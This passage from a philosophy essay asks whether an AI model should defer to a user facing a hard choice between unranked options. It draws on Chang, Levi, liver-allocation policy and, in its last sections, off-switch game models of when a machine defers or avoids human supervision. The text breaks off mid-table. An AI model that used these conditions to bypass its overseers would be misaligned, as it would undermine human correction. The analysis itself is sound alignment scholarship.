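Mara doesn't have to commit to either job. She might go because the recruiter keeps phoning, or stay because moving is a nuisance, without standing behind either fact. Chang calls this drifting and says law schools are full of people who do it. A drifter still chooses intentionally, and her choice isn't irrational, because her given reasons permit both options.

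She nevertheless told Cherwell that drifting "would be a shame". In the same interview, she compared AI making decisions for us to well-meaning parents choosing their child's profession, city and spouse. The parents may choose good options, and the child would not be irrational to go along with them. But the child becomes the person the parents wanted, and never uses the power to decide between lives that were equally open.

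By this reasoning, an assistant that accepts the job abroad on Mara's behalf deprives her of an occasion to commit, even though it doesn't leave her with a worse job. Asking her gives her that occasion but can't make her use it. She may still drift, for example by telling the assistant to pick whichever job involves less paperwork.

### Selecting without a new reason

Raz gives the will a smaller role. He holds that in many situations, reasons support several options and none more than the rest, which he calls the "Basic Belief" (Tenenbaum 2024, *The Hardness of the Practical Might*). On this view, both of Mara's jobs are eligible, and her will can select one without having to make it better.

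*Hard Choices* discusses Raz's example of someone who can have either a pear or a banana and wants the pear. For Raz, wanting something is not a reason to have it, so the want does not affect how the two fruits compare. But if they are incomparable, the want can make it rational to choose the pear. Chang objects that if the want was relevant to the comparison, Raz counts it twice, and if it was irrelevant, bringing it in afterwards replaces the original choice with a different one.

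Chang also mentions a reading of Raz that needs no such tie-breaker. On this reading, a choice is rational if there is some reason for it and no overall reason against it. Both of Mara's jobs pass that test. Chang rejects this reading as well, because she thinks nobody can choose rationally between options that do not compare at all. That standard seems demanding, and someone who finds it too demanding can keep Raz's view. Mara's choice would then settle which job she takes without making that job better for her than the other.

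Picking requires even less, because to pick is to select an option without a reason for choosing it over the alternative. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described it in 1977 as a rational agent's response to equally good options, such as Mara's two offers of the same post in identical offices. Chang would reserve picking for such cases. When options are incomparable, she says, people "plump" for one, which she regards as an arbitrary selection outside rational agency. Annalisa Costella disagrees with this restriction on picking, and argues in *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* (2024) that picking is legitimate in a hard choice but plumping is impermissible.

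If Mara can only pick, the settling rationale is much weaker, because a coin or the assistant could pick just as well. The assistant would then need another reason to leave the choice to her, such as her right to run her own life.

### What is left to think about

Tenenbaum raises a difficulty for all of these accounts. He imagines an academic who has advised many colleagues on early retirement and has always found that retiring and staying on were on a par for them. Now she faces the same decision. She has no reason to think she is unusual, so she can be practically certain that her own options are on a par too. If that were all there was to know, she could choose either one without deliberating further. Yet it would be bizarre for her to do so, and just as inappropriate for a colleague to decide that way just because she assured him that his options were on a par.

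Chang seems well placed to explain this, because on her account a person who finds two options on a par still has to decide what to stand for. Tenenbaum doubts that people actually do this. If Mara had reasons to become the sort of person who puts excitement first, these would be given reasons, and they would already have counted in favour of the job abroad. If she has no such reasons, it is unclear what she would be deliberating about. People in these cases also seem to deliberate as they did before, weighing the merits of each option again.

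One could reply that people don't commit by drawing a conclusion from reasons, so committing doesn't need reasons of its own. Going over the merits again might be how Mara finds out which of them she can stand behind. But this reply makes the final step less like deliberation than Chang's talk of rational agency suggests. Chang answered Tenenbaum in the same journal, and Tenenbaum responded in *The Hard Things about Hard Choices?* (2024).

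Whoever is right, the academic's case shows that an assistant would not be telling Mara enough if it said only that her two jobs were on a par. She would still want to see the contracts, the hours and the price of flights home while she decided.

### A machine that recognises hard choices

Chang's proposal for AI follows from her account of commitment. *Human in the Loop!* lists several ways to involve a person in a machine's decisions. For example, an autonomous weapon may need a human to launch it, or a human may be able to abort the action it has selected. Chang proposes, in a passage that Wang quotes, that in hard choices "a machine should halt its processing and await human input".

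Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, compares a person making an ordinary decision to a detective looking for the right answer, who would welcome a machine that is better at finding it. A hard choice has no right answer, and the person making it is more like an author writing the next line of her own story. Kozlovski thinks it would be easy to write an algorithm that told people what to do in such cases, but objects that they would give up the power to shape who they are.

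Chang leads a project to build such systems. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes two applications. In recruitment, a rule-based system compares candidates on criteria that people have programmed. If two candidates are on a par, it flags the choice, and the hiring committee clarifies which values matter most in this case. Its answer affects both the appointment and the algorithm from then on. The second is an app for personal choices that uses a large language model. A user describes a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and elicits commitments that could resolve it. The project is small, lasting one year and using simplified models.

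The two rationales can look similar in practice. An engineer watching the recruitment system would see it ask a question and adjust its weights, as a machine in an assistance game might. But the machine in the assistance game would be estimating weights that the committee already had, whereas on Chang's account the committee had no exact weights until it answered.

Wang objects that Chang's proposal does not specify whether it concerns language models that give advice or algorithms that make decisions directly. He also objects that Chang assumes machines ought to recognise hard choices, although people have long been content to let ordinary software decide things without this ability. Finally, Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and Wang argues that no existing AI responds to reasons.

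The first complaint is a fair criticism of the chapter, though the Oxford project at least names its systems. The last seems to miss the point in a case like Mara's, where the reasons that have run out are hers. An assistant would have to represent those reasons accurately, but it would not need any of its own. Wang's second complaint is harder to dismiss because it raises the question of what goes wrong if the machine simply proceeds.

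### What parity puts out of a machine's reach

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that AI cannot and should not make hard choices, in which the options are on a par. Machine learning needs an objective function, which scores each result with a single number and so, like a utility function, cannot represent parity. A machine therefore can't resolve a hard choice by calculating which option scores highest.

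Goodman applies this to Stuart Russell's plan for machines that learn from people's behaviour what they value. He thinks the plan fails because what people value depends partly on reasons they generate themselves, which their outward behaviour does not reveal. In the example of the sealed envelope that holds Mara's utility function, some of the numbers are missing until she commits. Goodman also claims that humans have nothing like a reward function, but his argument supports only his weaker claim that such a function sometimes cannot represent a person's goals. In version one, for example, Mara does have a preference, and the assistant can learn it.

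Goodman's main example is a system that recommends job candidates and should treat men and women fairly. One definition of fairness requires that good candidates have the same chance of a recommendation whatever their sex. Another requires that men and women in general have the same chance. A third requires that the system not use a candidate's sex. Goodman cites a survey that found more than twenty definitions, and a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common conditions generally cannot all hold together. He concludes that some of the definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one before a machine can apply it.

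The proof shows only that designers must give something up, which is true of nearly every decision, including those with a clear best answer. To show that two definitions are on a par, Goodman would also need something like the small-improvement test, in which a slightly improved version of one definition is still no better than the other. He relies instead on the idea that fairness is an essentially contested concept, about which people can keep disagreeing for good reasons. That idea makes parity plausible but does not prove it.

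Goodman also thinks that drifting can be worse than a shame. He mentions the narrator of Camus's *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder, and Hannah Arendt's remarks on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. But these people drifted into things that their given reasons plainly ruled out, so their cases do not show that anything is wrong with drifting between two good jobs.

Laitinen and Sahlgren explain the limit in terms of normative power. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but it has no will or personal autonomy of the kind that others should respect, so its "choice" creates no reason for anyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren see three problems with having designers supply the missing commitment in advance, for example by programming Mara's assistant always to rank staying with friends above exciting work of this kind.

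- The assistant no longer recognises a hard choice. By its settings, staying is simply better.
- New hard choices can appear nearby. The setting may rank staying above the original job abroad and leave it open how staying compares with the same job at higher pay.
- The designers may have no standing to make the commitment. Only the chair of a meeting can exercise the chair's powers, and nobody can make the meeting's decision before it meets. Someone who rigs a voting machine certainly exercises power, but does not thereby cast the citizens' votes.

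Users are better placed than designers, but Laitinen and Sahlgren think that an autonomous robot's choices are not its user's choices. Settings that a user chose beforehand run into new hard cases, just as the designers' settings do. For the user to make a particular hard choice, a delivery robot would have to stop and phone her. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept this as an option but point out that it limits how autonomous such robots can be. They present their argument as a doubt about applying Chang's view to robots, but it does not undermine her proposal, because the machine she proposes is supposed to ask a human in hard cases.

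On Chang's account, people create will-based reasons for themselves, so the argument would still favour asking Mara even if machines acquired wills. Wang considers machines that might one day resolve hard choices by revising their own objectives, as people sometimes do, though no known technology allows this. If Mara's assistant could do this, it might come to favour exciting work, but that would be its own commitment. Mara's best friend has a will too, and can't commit to a career on her behalf. Chang grants that a machine could predict how someone would commit, but Cheng reports that Chang thinks the person still has to make the commitment.

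The argument is less clear when a choice belongs to many people, because deferring to a human leaves open which human should decide. A hiring committee can decide by vote, but the candidates and the public have an interest in what counts as fair. Laitinen and Sahlgren make a similar point about autonomous vehicles, whose choices affect people other than the owner.

### Tossing a coin

Chang also makes a claim about coin tosses that would sharply separate the two rationales. She writes that a machine facing uncertainty is always "intrinsically" permitted to toss a coin, as if it were choosing between two black boxes. She says the same about options that cannot be compared and about cases in which a vague word leaves the answer open. But she thinks tossing a coin is never intrinsically permissible in a hard choice.

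In version one, the first part of this claim looks wrong. Accepting at once was worth 2.8 on average and declining was worth 0, so tossing a coin between them is worth 1.4. That is half of the most the assistant could achieve without asking Mara, and less than a quarter of the 6 it could achieve by asking her, if she never errs.

Whether the toss is permitted in version one depends on the word "intrinsically", which Chang defines as "on the basis of how the options relate to one another", as opposed to considerations such as popularity or saving time. There are two obvious ways to apply this definition, and neither permits the toss. If it refers to how the jobs actually relate, one of them is better for Mara, which is a reason to take that one. If it refers to how they relate given what the assistant knows, accepting has the higher expected value, which is a reason to accept.

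The comparison with black boxes fits only when nothing the assistant knows favours either job. With payoffs of 10 and −8, this happens when there is a 4/9 chance that Mara would rather go. Accepting, declining and tossing a coin are then all worth zero on average. Asking her is still worth about 4.4, because it is like looking inside the boxes.

Chang's claim therefore holds only if "intrinsically" excludes both the odds and the chance to find out more. The claim is then just that the assistant's lack of a verdict about which job is better does not in itself rule out a coin toss. This may be true, but it is of little use to an assistant, which should act on both of the excluded considerations.

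In version two, a coin toss does not have this drawback, because neither job is worse for Mara. Chang's objection seems to come from the way *Hard Choices* pairs each relation between options with a fitting response. Picking, by a coin or otherwise, fits equally good options, so a person who tosses a coin between options on a par treats them as if they were equally good. This is hard to reconcile with her view that drifting is rational. If Mara may choose by the amount of paperwork, it is unclear why she may not choose by a coin. Perhaps the difference is that a drifter still responds, however idly, to something about the options, while the result of a coin toss is unrelated to them. That difference is real, but it only weakly supports the claim that one should "never" toss a coin between options on a par.

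### Toasters and holidays

The claim is hardest to believe about small choices. Chang holds that a choice is hard because of how the options relate, whatever the stakes, and her examples include hairstyles, desserts and toaster ovens. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. He finds a coin toss entirely appropriate for that choice, though he agrees with Chang that it would be unfitting for Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother.

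Chang can reply that the toss is still intrinsically wrong for the holiday, but that an extrinsic reason, such as saving an evening of discussion, outweighs this. That reply protects the claim but implies that the intrinsic objection can be very weak, since a few minutes' convenience would override it when someone is buying a toaster.

In *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) report experiments with ordinary people. Most participants found a random procedure appropriate even in hard cases, and they were no less willing to toss a coin in those cases than when two options were equally good. This counts against the idea that people recognise hard choices by their reluctance to toss a coin. It counts less against Chang, because her claim concerns what people should do and because participants who approved of the coin may have been thinking of the time it would save.

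Another of their experiments raises doubt about whether small choices are often hard. Participants named two drinks, two events or two courses of study, neither of which they thought better than the other, and then imagined a 5% discount on one. Of the people asked about drinks, 21 still thought neither was better, which suggests a hard choice. But only 6 of those 21 then said that the discounted drink was better than the same drink at full price, compared with 17 of 29 for courses of study. If people did not see the discount as an improvement, their answers do not show that the drinks were unranked, and the drinks may simply have been equal. This result is uncertain, because the earlier questions probably influenced answers to the last one. When Reuter and Messerli asked other people only the last question, 85% preferred the discounted drink.

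Kozlovski argues that the stakes do not determine which decisions people should keep, since machines already trade stocks and drive cars. By his test, Mara's assistant could manage her savings but should ask her which of two toasters to buy. Most people would probably want the reverse, or at least want to hear about the savings first. Chang's account explains what Mara can do with a hard choice, but not how much the opportunity to make it is worth to her. For a toaster, it may be worth less than the time it takes to read the assistant's message.

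## Why unranked options permit deference but do not require it

If neither of Mara's jobs is better for her, the assistant can't determine which one to take by calculating her interests. Someone has to choose, but it doesn't follow that Mara must. Since neither job is worse for her, the assistant does not fail her whether it accepts or declines the job abroad. It may leave the choice to her but, as far as this argument goes, it may also make the choice itself.

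### Excluding the worse options

Theories of choice with incomplete preferences are mostly about which options to rule out. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed one in *Hard Choices* (1986). He argued that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values against one another, and that a rational choice then only has to be "admissible", not the best.

Suppose there are several acceptable ways to weigh excitement against friends, and each gives a complete ranking of Mara's options. An option is undominated if no available alternative beats it on every ranking. The rule of maximality allows every undominated option. E-admissibility, Levi's own rule, allows an option only if it comes first, or ties for first, on at least one ranking. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that maximality requires an option to do at least as well as each rival on some ranking,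 which can differ from rival to rival, while E-admissibility requires it to do at least as well as all its rivals on the same ranking.

Both rules exclude the job abroad if Mara can have the same job with an extra thousand euros, but neither excludes staying. Most of the literature applies these rules to people who cannot settle on exact probabilities, but Levi also covers someone who knows all the facts and has several permissible utility functions, as Mara does in version two.

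Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that the rules always agree when there are only two options. Both therefore allow either of Mara's jobs. They can disagree when there is a third option. Suppose the foreign employer also offers a split post, with alternate months abroad and at home. The job abroad scores 10 for excitement and 0 for friends, and staying scores 0 and 10. The split post scores only 4 on each because of all the packing and flying. Any weight on excitement from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable, and the remaining weight goes to friends.

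| Weight on excitement | Job abroad | Staying | Split post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The split post beats the job abroad in the top row and beats staying in the bottom row. Neither alternative beats it in every row, so maximality allows it. But E-admissibility excludes it because it never comes first: at any weight, one of the other jobs scores at least 5. The example follows a pattern in Levi's *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), where two allied leaders disagree about a war. One wants to stay, the other wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second, but closer to their worst option than to their best.

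Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, counts such results against E-admissibility. Mara may take the split post when the only alternative is the job abroad or when the only alternative is staying, so it seems odd to forbid it when she has all three options. Levi accepts the oddity and concludes that some choices cannot be judged two options at a time. An argument from Troffaes supports Levi. A coin toss between the job abroad and staying has an average score of 5 at every weight, so it beats the split post on every ranking. Once the toss counts as an option, maximality excludes the split post too. This argument will not persuade anyone who agrees with Chang that tossing a coin in a hard choice is never intrinsically permissible.

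The verdict also depends on which weights are acceptable. If the split post scored 6 on both considerations, it would come first at a weight of 0.5, so E-admissibility would allow it. But if only 0.3 and 0.7 were acceptable, it would come second at both and be ruled out. Levi thinks that anyone who accepts two weightings should also accept those in between, though some who share his rule disagree. An assistant that represented Mara's values by only those two weightings would never offer her the split post, even though it is a good compromise.

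### Asking as a third option

We can treat asking Mara the same way. Suppose she would pick arbitrarily, with an even chance of naming either job, and that dealing with the message burdens her by 1 on the same scale. Asking then has an average score of 5 − 1 = 4 at every weight, the same as the split post, so maximality allows it but E-admissibility excludes it. E-admissibility would exclude asking for any burden above zero, because the average of the two jobs' scores is never higher than the better score. If the assistant may toss a coin itself, maximality also excludes asking, since the toss gives Mara the same odds and spares her the message.

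In version one, asking Mara could be worth the burden because her answer would show which job she preferred. In version two, her answer has no such value, so the lack of a ranking makes deference permissible only if asking is no burden or something else counts in its favour. This assumes that it makes no difference to Mara who chooses.

Even when asking has no downside, permitting an assistant to ask gives little assurance that it will. An assistant that always accepts the job abroad without asking breaks neither rule, and to an observer it would look like one that ranked that job first. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post on LessWrong, warns against confusing what an agent must choose with what it happens to choose. A reader replied that the difference hardly matters for shutting a system down. That seems right for deference too, if the aim is to know beforehand that the system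 will ask.

### Livers and train lines

Analysts sometimes exclude the worse options themselves and leave the rest to people. Wang gives the example of a study on how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers over a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit, which can damage them. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated hundreds of policies using American records from 2010 and 2011. In one family of policies, the most urgent cases near the donor hospital come first, and the other candidates get a score:

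score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital

If λ is zero, urgency alone decides and livers may go anywhere in the country. A larger λ keeps them closer to the donor.

For each policy, the analysts recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how transplants were spread across levels of severity. They could then identify the dominated policies, meaning those for which some other policy did better on at least one measure and no worse on the others. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers. Once someone has fixed λ, the formula ranks the candidates, so nobody needs to deliberate when a liver arrives.

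The remaining policies were not necessarily unranked. A policy that saved a few miles of transport but caused a hundred more deaths could pass this test, and hardly anyone would struggle to reject it. Wang observes that being undominated on a list of objectives does not make a choice hard. The test in effect allows every way of weighing the objectives, including absurd ones, so part of the policymakers' job is to reject policies that only an absurd weighting would favour.

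In February 2020, the American transplant network introduced an allocation policy based on fixed-size circles around the donor hospital. According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, critics objected that the policy ignored population. A circle around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while an equal circle around Salt Lake City is mostly thinly populated. Hospitals followed the rule the policymakers chose, but that choice didn't settle whether the rule was fair. The network had already begun to move all its organ policies towards continuous scores, and *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes tools that let policymakers explore the trade-offs among them.

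Researchers in multi-objective planning, which deals with plans that serve several goals at once, call this arrangement decision support. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguish it from cases where the goals have weights that nobody knows yet. Their example is a transport system that should keep journeys short and pollution low, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. A planner can prepare the best plan for each possible price, then use the one that matches the day's price. In decision support, the planner never gets such a number. If a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, nobody may be able to say how much the loss matters, so the users choose one of the remaining plans.

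The unknown-price case fits the evidence rationale, except that the missing fact comes from a market, so the agent doesn't have to ask a human. Decision support looks more like the settling rationale, but Roijers and colleagues assume that users apply a function that turns each plan into a single number, even if it is "implicit and hidden" in their thinking. If so, the users' choice reveals a ranking they already had. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) makes a similar assumption: although nobody ever knows the user's utility function explicitly, the agent should always aim to maximise the user's utility. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes and colleagues (2021) call decision support almost identical to the case of an unknown utility function. They add an interactive version, in which the agent learns the user's preferences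 while it learns about its environment.

The software could work the same way for users who had no hidden ranking at all. Roijers and colleagues also give a practical reason for decision support that applies to both kinds of user, since people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to state weights for hypothetical ones. The danger is that the software first applies Levi's test, discarding plans that would not be best under any weights. With simple weighted sums, it would discard Mara's split post before she saw it. That might have been the offer she wanted if she disliked extremes and cared more about having some of each good than about the total.

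### What could make deference a requirement

Bradley treats the exclusion rules as grounds for rejecting options, not for endorsing whatever remains, so the remaining options may still have to meet a further requirement. He compares this to a vegetarian who rules out every dish with meat, which does not put the remaining dishes on a par. Similarly, the assistant's own pick may survive a comparison of the two jobs and still be wrong for some other reason. At least three reasons could play this role, and they do not cover the same cases.

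Perhaps Mara should choose because the choice shapes her own life. This is persuasive for a career, since she is the one who will live in the chosen city, near her friends or away from them. Wang writes that if Sartre's student had reached his decision to fight by deliberating, he would have remade himself, which a coin toss could not have done. But this reason has little force when the choice is between toasters. It also gives no reason to leave liver policy to policymakers, because that policy mostly shapes patients' lives, and patients cannot each have their own rule. The reason also doesn't depend on the options being unranked, since a career shapes Mara's life just as much in version one, where one of the jobs is better for her.

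Chang's account suggests another premise, that only Mara's commitment can create the missing reason. This premise depends on how the options relate, not on what is at stake, so if it is true, it applies to choosing a toaster as well as a career. But it implies only that the assistant can't supply the reason, not that anyone needs it. Chang accepts that Mara may rationally drift into either job, so it is unclear why the assistant may not choose either one for her. To rule that out, Chang would have to add that Mara gains something by acting on a reason she created herself, which is plausible for a career but much less so for a toaster.

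This premise is even harder to defend for choices that affect others. Goodman's argument about fairness would rule out a machine choosing λ, but it would not establish which person should choose it. An official who commits to geographic equality may gain a reason to favour it, but it is hard to see why that should matter to a patient who waits longer as a result.

The remaining premise is that the person has the standing to decide, and it applies best to the case of the livers. Policymakers can hold an office that entitles them to choose a rule for everyone, and others can hold them to account for it. Mara likewise has the standing to choose her job and her toaster. But people can delegate decisions, and Mara has already authorised the assistant to accept or decline the offer. Whether it must ask her again depends on what she meant. Someone who hands over a career decision probably expects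 the assistant to apply her priorities, and would be surprised to learn that it had picked an option when those priorities didn't settle the choice. Someone who tells an assistant to buy a toaster probably just wants a toaster and won't mind the assistant picking between unranked options.

Of the three, standing seems the most plausible basis for requiring deference, but it applies whether or not the options are ranked, since Mara is entitled to take a job that is worse for her. The lack of a ranking in version two removes a reason against deferring, but the reason to defer is still her standing. In version one, the assistant might object that Mara could name the wrong job by mistake and would do better if it chose. It can't make that objection in version two, because neither job is worse than the other.

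### Wang's three responses

Wang lists three things a system could do once it has recognised a choice as hard. It could hand the choice to a human, pick arbitrarily, most likely at random, or resolve the choice, by which he means coming to prefer one option through deliberation.

Wang objects to always handing over hard choices on practical grounds. A self-driving car selects a path at every time step, balancing safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Many of these choices could be hard, and a car that passed them all to the driver would defeat its purpose and create severe hazards. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems. Healthcare seems too broad a category to include here. A patient choosing between two treatments may have weeks to think, and it would be odd to deny her the choice because some other medical decisions must be made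 in seconds. Wang is more careful when he says that recognising hard choices matters most where an agent does not have to choose very often or very fast.

The liver study suggests that people can stay involved in frequent decisions by choosing the rule and letting the system apply it. Self-driving cars already have such rules. Their planners score each path with a weighted sum, and engineers adjust the weights until the car does well in test scenarios. But Wang notes that nobody claims these weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks. If standing is what matters, regulators have a reason to set at least some of the weights, much as transplant policymakers set λ. The drawback, which Laitinen and Sahlgren identified for settings fixed in advance, is that the system no longer recognises the individual case as hard.

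Picking is faster and cheaper than asking, and may be fairer. For choices more important than a holiday, Wang worries about accountability, because randomising cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility. As he admits, this counts against an AI picking only if an AI can be accountable, which most philosophers doubt. If they are right, the people who installed the randomiser would still have to answer for using it.

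Wang is unsure whether anyone should build a machine that resolves hard choices by revising its own objectives. Designers might struggle to keep the revisions within safe limits or to explain the resulting decisions. Some trade-offs between values may also be for humans to make even if a machine could make them, which is the earlier premise about standing. But Wang says we would have some reason to try building such a machine if there are cases where neither handing the choice to humans nor picking an option is suitable.

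The argument for letting the machine resolve the choice applies only to emergencies that nobody foresaw. A car that has half a second to distribute a serious risk between two groups of pedestrians has no time to ask, and a coin toss seems too casual for the stakes. But people with the standing to choose a rule for this case could have done so years earlier.

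## The off-switch game when the human's values are unranked

The human in the original off-switch game has one utility function, so the game cannot describe version two of Mara's choice. Benavoli and colleagues generalized it to people with several utility functions that can conflict, such as one for career and one for family. Their first paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, appeared in February 2025, and a longer one followed in December. Both papers start with a single utility function and then extend the results to several.

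### A game that begins with a message

In a signalling game, a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on it. Here the human is the sender. She knows what she wants, and her message is a list of choices she has made between pairs of options. The machine estimates her utility function from the list and proposes a change to what she would otherwise do. It then has the same three moves as in the original game, and the two players again share the payoff.

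The February paper's example is a cook looking for the right amount of butter in a risotto. She tells the machine she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The machine starts with a wide range of curves that might describe her taste and keeps those that fit her answers. Many quite different curves still fit after 8 comparisons, and far fewer after 30. Even then, the machine learns only how she ranks the amounts, because any curve with the same ranking fits her answers equally well.

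In Mara's case, staying is the status quo and the job abroad is the proposed change. The original game gave the robot a belief about U, but this machine has to form its belief from data, as a real assistant would.

The human can also make mistakes. Wängberg and colleagues modelled a fallible human as someone who sometimes pursues the opposite of her own interests, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic. Their human misjudges each option by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. She therefore names the job abroad with probability

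Φ((value of the job − value of staying) / (√2 × σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. She is right almost every time when the difference is large compared with σ, and close to guessing when it is small.

### Four combinations of certainty and error

The central result, Proposition 1 in the December paper, covers four cases.

| | Machine is certain of her utilities | Machine is uncertain |
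|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

The original theorem covers the top right case, and in the top left case the machine already knows Mara's answer. In the bottom left case, asking can only introduce mistakes. If the assistant is sure that the job is worth 10 to Mara and staying is worth 0, and it expects her to name the wrong one a tenth of the time, asking her has an expected value of 9, while accepting the job without asking is worth 10.

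The paper's formula for the bottom right case fills several lines, but it simplifies. Let m be the average advantage of the job in the machine's estimate, and let q be the standard deviation of that estimate. Asking then beats the better of accepting and declining by

(q²/s) × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s), where s² = q² + 2σ²

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The two terms are a gain and a loss, as in the formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose m and σ are both 1. If q is also 1, the result is about −0.09 and the assistant accepts without asking. If q is 2, the result is about 0.26 and it asks.

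A slightly different model of human error gives an even simpler rule. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) is mainly about groups of machines, but it also proves a result for one machine and the error-prone human of the original game. If the machine's belief about U has mean μ and variance σ², it defers exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), where β measures how unreliable the human is. If μ and β are both 1, the machine defers only when the variance is at least 2.

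Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a machine will remain under an error-prone human's supervision only if it is uncertain about her utilities. The February paper describes every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch, while the December paper more cautiously calls it avoiding human supervision. The second description fits Mara's assistant better, because the assistant could decline a job without asking her and without disabling its off switch.

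### A thousand simulated games

Both papers report the same simulation. In each of 1,000 games, the program drew a random utility function, generated 30 error-prone comparisons from it with σ set to 1, and gave them to four versions of the machine. One version kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would. The other three tracked their uncertainty, using approximations that ranged from fast and rough to slow and accurate.

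The version with a single best estimate never deferred. The other three often agreed with one another, and the slowest method came closest to the optimal decisions.

The first finding was inevitable, because a machine that treats its estimate as certain and knows that the human errs is in the bottom left case of the table in every game, whether it has seen three comparisons or three million. Comparing the other three versions is more informative. It supports the paper's reply to the objection, which Neth also makes, that exact updating is computationally intractable. The reply is that even a rough estimate of uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer that a single best guess does not. The paper leaves open how a machine should update over time, so it does not answer Neth's further worry about machines that doubt their own updating.

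The simulated machines also began with correct assumptions about how the program drew the utility functions and how often the human erred. The February paper acknowledges that real machines are unlikely to have such accurate starting beliefs, and that its guarantees fail in the setting of Garber and colleagues, where the human and the machine know different things about the world.

### The cost of another message

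If each message reduces the payoff, the top left case changes too. Mara has already sent her 30 comparisons when the assistant decides whether to accept, decline or ask, so they reduce the payoff equally for all three options, but asking requires one more message. A machine that is certain of her utilities then never defers, even if she never errs, because the extra message breaks the tie against asking. An uncertain machine weighs the loss from that message against the expected gain from asking, as before.

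Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values her supervisory role should not penalise messages. Leaving the burden of messages out of the machine's objective would preserve the tie, but Mara would still bear that burden.

Their way of measuring the cost of a message is also odd. A utility function has no natural unit, so they set the cost to a fraction of the absolute value of the status quo. The cost is therefore zero if staying counts as 0 and the job as 10, but positive if staying counts as 100 and the job as 110, even though both pairs of numbers describe the same preferences.

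What the machine chooses to propose also affects the number of messages. It might look for the option that would improve Mara's life most, or for the one she is most likely to accept. The authors call the second strategy "corporate". If the machine is certain and she never errs, any improvement, however small, meets the second strategy's goal, so the machine can come back with another small improvement the next day. They observe that companies that charge for AI by use profit from frequent interaction.

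### When she has to name a winner

Both papers consider a human who may answer that she cannot tell two options apart. She has a single utility function, so one option is usually better, but the difference is too small for her to notice. The model subtracts a small penalty from the payoff when she gives this answer, so a machine that knows her utilities will not ask her to choose between options this close in utility.

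In version two, Mara can see how the jobs differ, but she has no fixed rate for trading her career against her family. Suppose each job has a score for her career and a score for her family. Staying scores (5, 8) and the job abroad scores (9, 3), so the job abroad is 4 points better for her career and 5 points worse for her family.

The December paper analyses what happens if someone makes her name a winner anyway, as the people who collect data for training language models usually do. She settles on a weight for career, gives the rest to family, and names the job with the higher total. But the weight is not the same every time. If it averages t and varies around t with standard deviation τ, she names the job abroad with probability of about

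Φ((t × a + (1 − t) × b) / (τ × |a − b|))

where a and b are its advantages for career and family, here 4 and −5. With t at 0.5 and τ at 0.05, this is about 13%. So if she faced the same choice a hundred times, she would name the job abroad about 13 times and her present job the rest.

A machine that assumes Mara has one utility function will treat the 13 answers as mistakes. At her average weight, staying is worth 6.5 and the job abroad is worth 6, so asking her is worth about 6.43 and declining without asking is worth 6.5. If the machine is certain of those numbers, it declines the job without asking her. But the answers look like mistakes only because the machine treats her average weight as her true ranking. She has no such ranking, and none of her answers was a mistake.

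The formula also shows that these apparent errors, unlike ordinary ones, don't become rarer as the differences between the options grow. If both differences were ten times as large, Mara would still name the job abroad 13% of the time, because the top and bottom of the fraction would grow by the same factor. Someone who misjudges each option by a random amount, with a fixed typical size, would almost never get such a large difference wrong. A machine that assumes ordinary noise will therefore misinterpret Mara most badly in the choices that matter most to her.

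Benavoli and colleagues infer that current methods of training AI on people's preferences are "flawed from the start". They identify a real fault in the data, but it affects deference less than that phrase suggests. A machine that is certain of a rational human's utilities does equally well whether or not it asks her. Forced comparisons break that tie, but so would the slightest penalty for sending a message. If the machine is uncertain, forced comparisons remove the guarantee that deferring is optimal, but the machine may still calculate that deferring is best.

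### Two scores for each job

The proposed remedy lets Mara say that neither option is better and has the machine learn both of her utility functions. Each payoff then becomes a list of scores, and one option can dominate another in the same sense as with the liver policies.

The off-switch game needs a rule for what deferring yields when neither option dominates. The February paper assigns one payoff when the proposal is better and another when the status quo is better, but none when they are unranked. In the December paper, the human accepts the proposal only if it is better and otherwise keeps the status quo, so Mara would stay unless the job abroad were better on both scores.

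Suppose that staying scores (5, 8) and that the job abroad is equally likely to score (9, 9) or (9, 3), depending on how well Mara's family would settle there. Mara knows which score is correct, but the assistant does not.

| Assistant's move | If the job is (9, 9) | If the job is (9, 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
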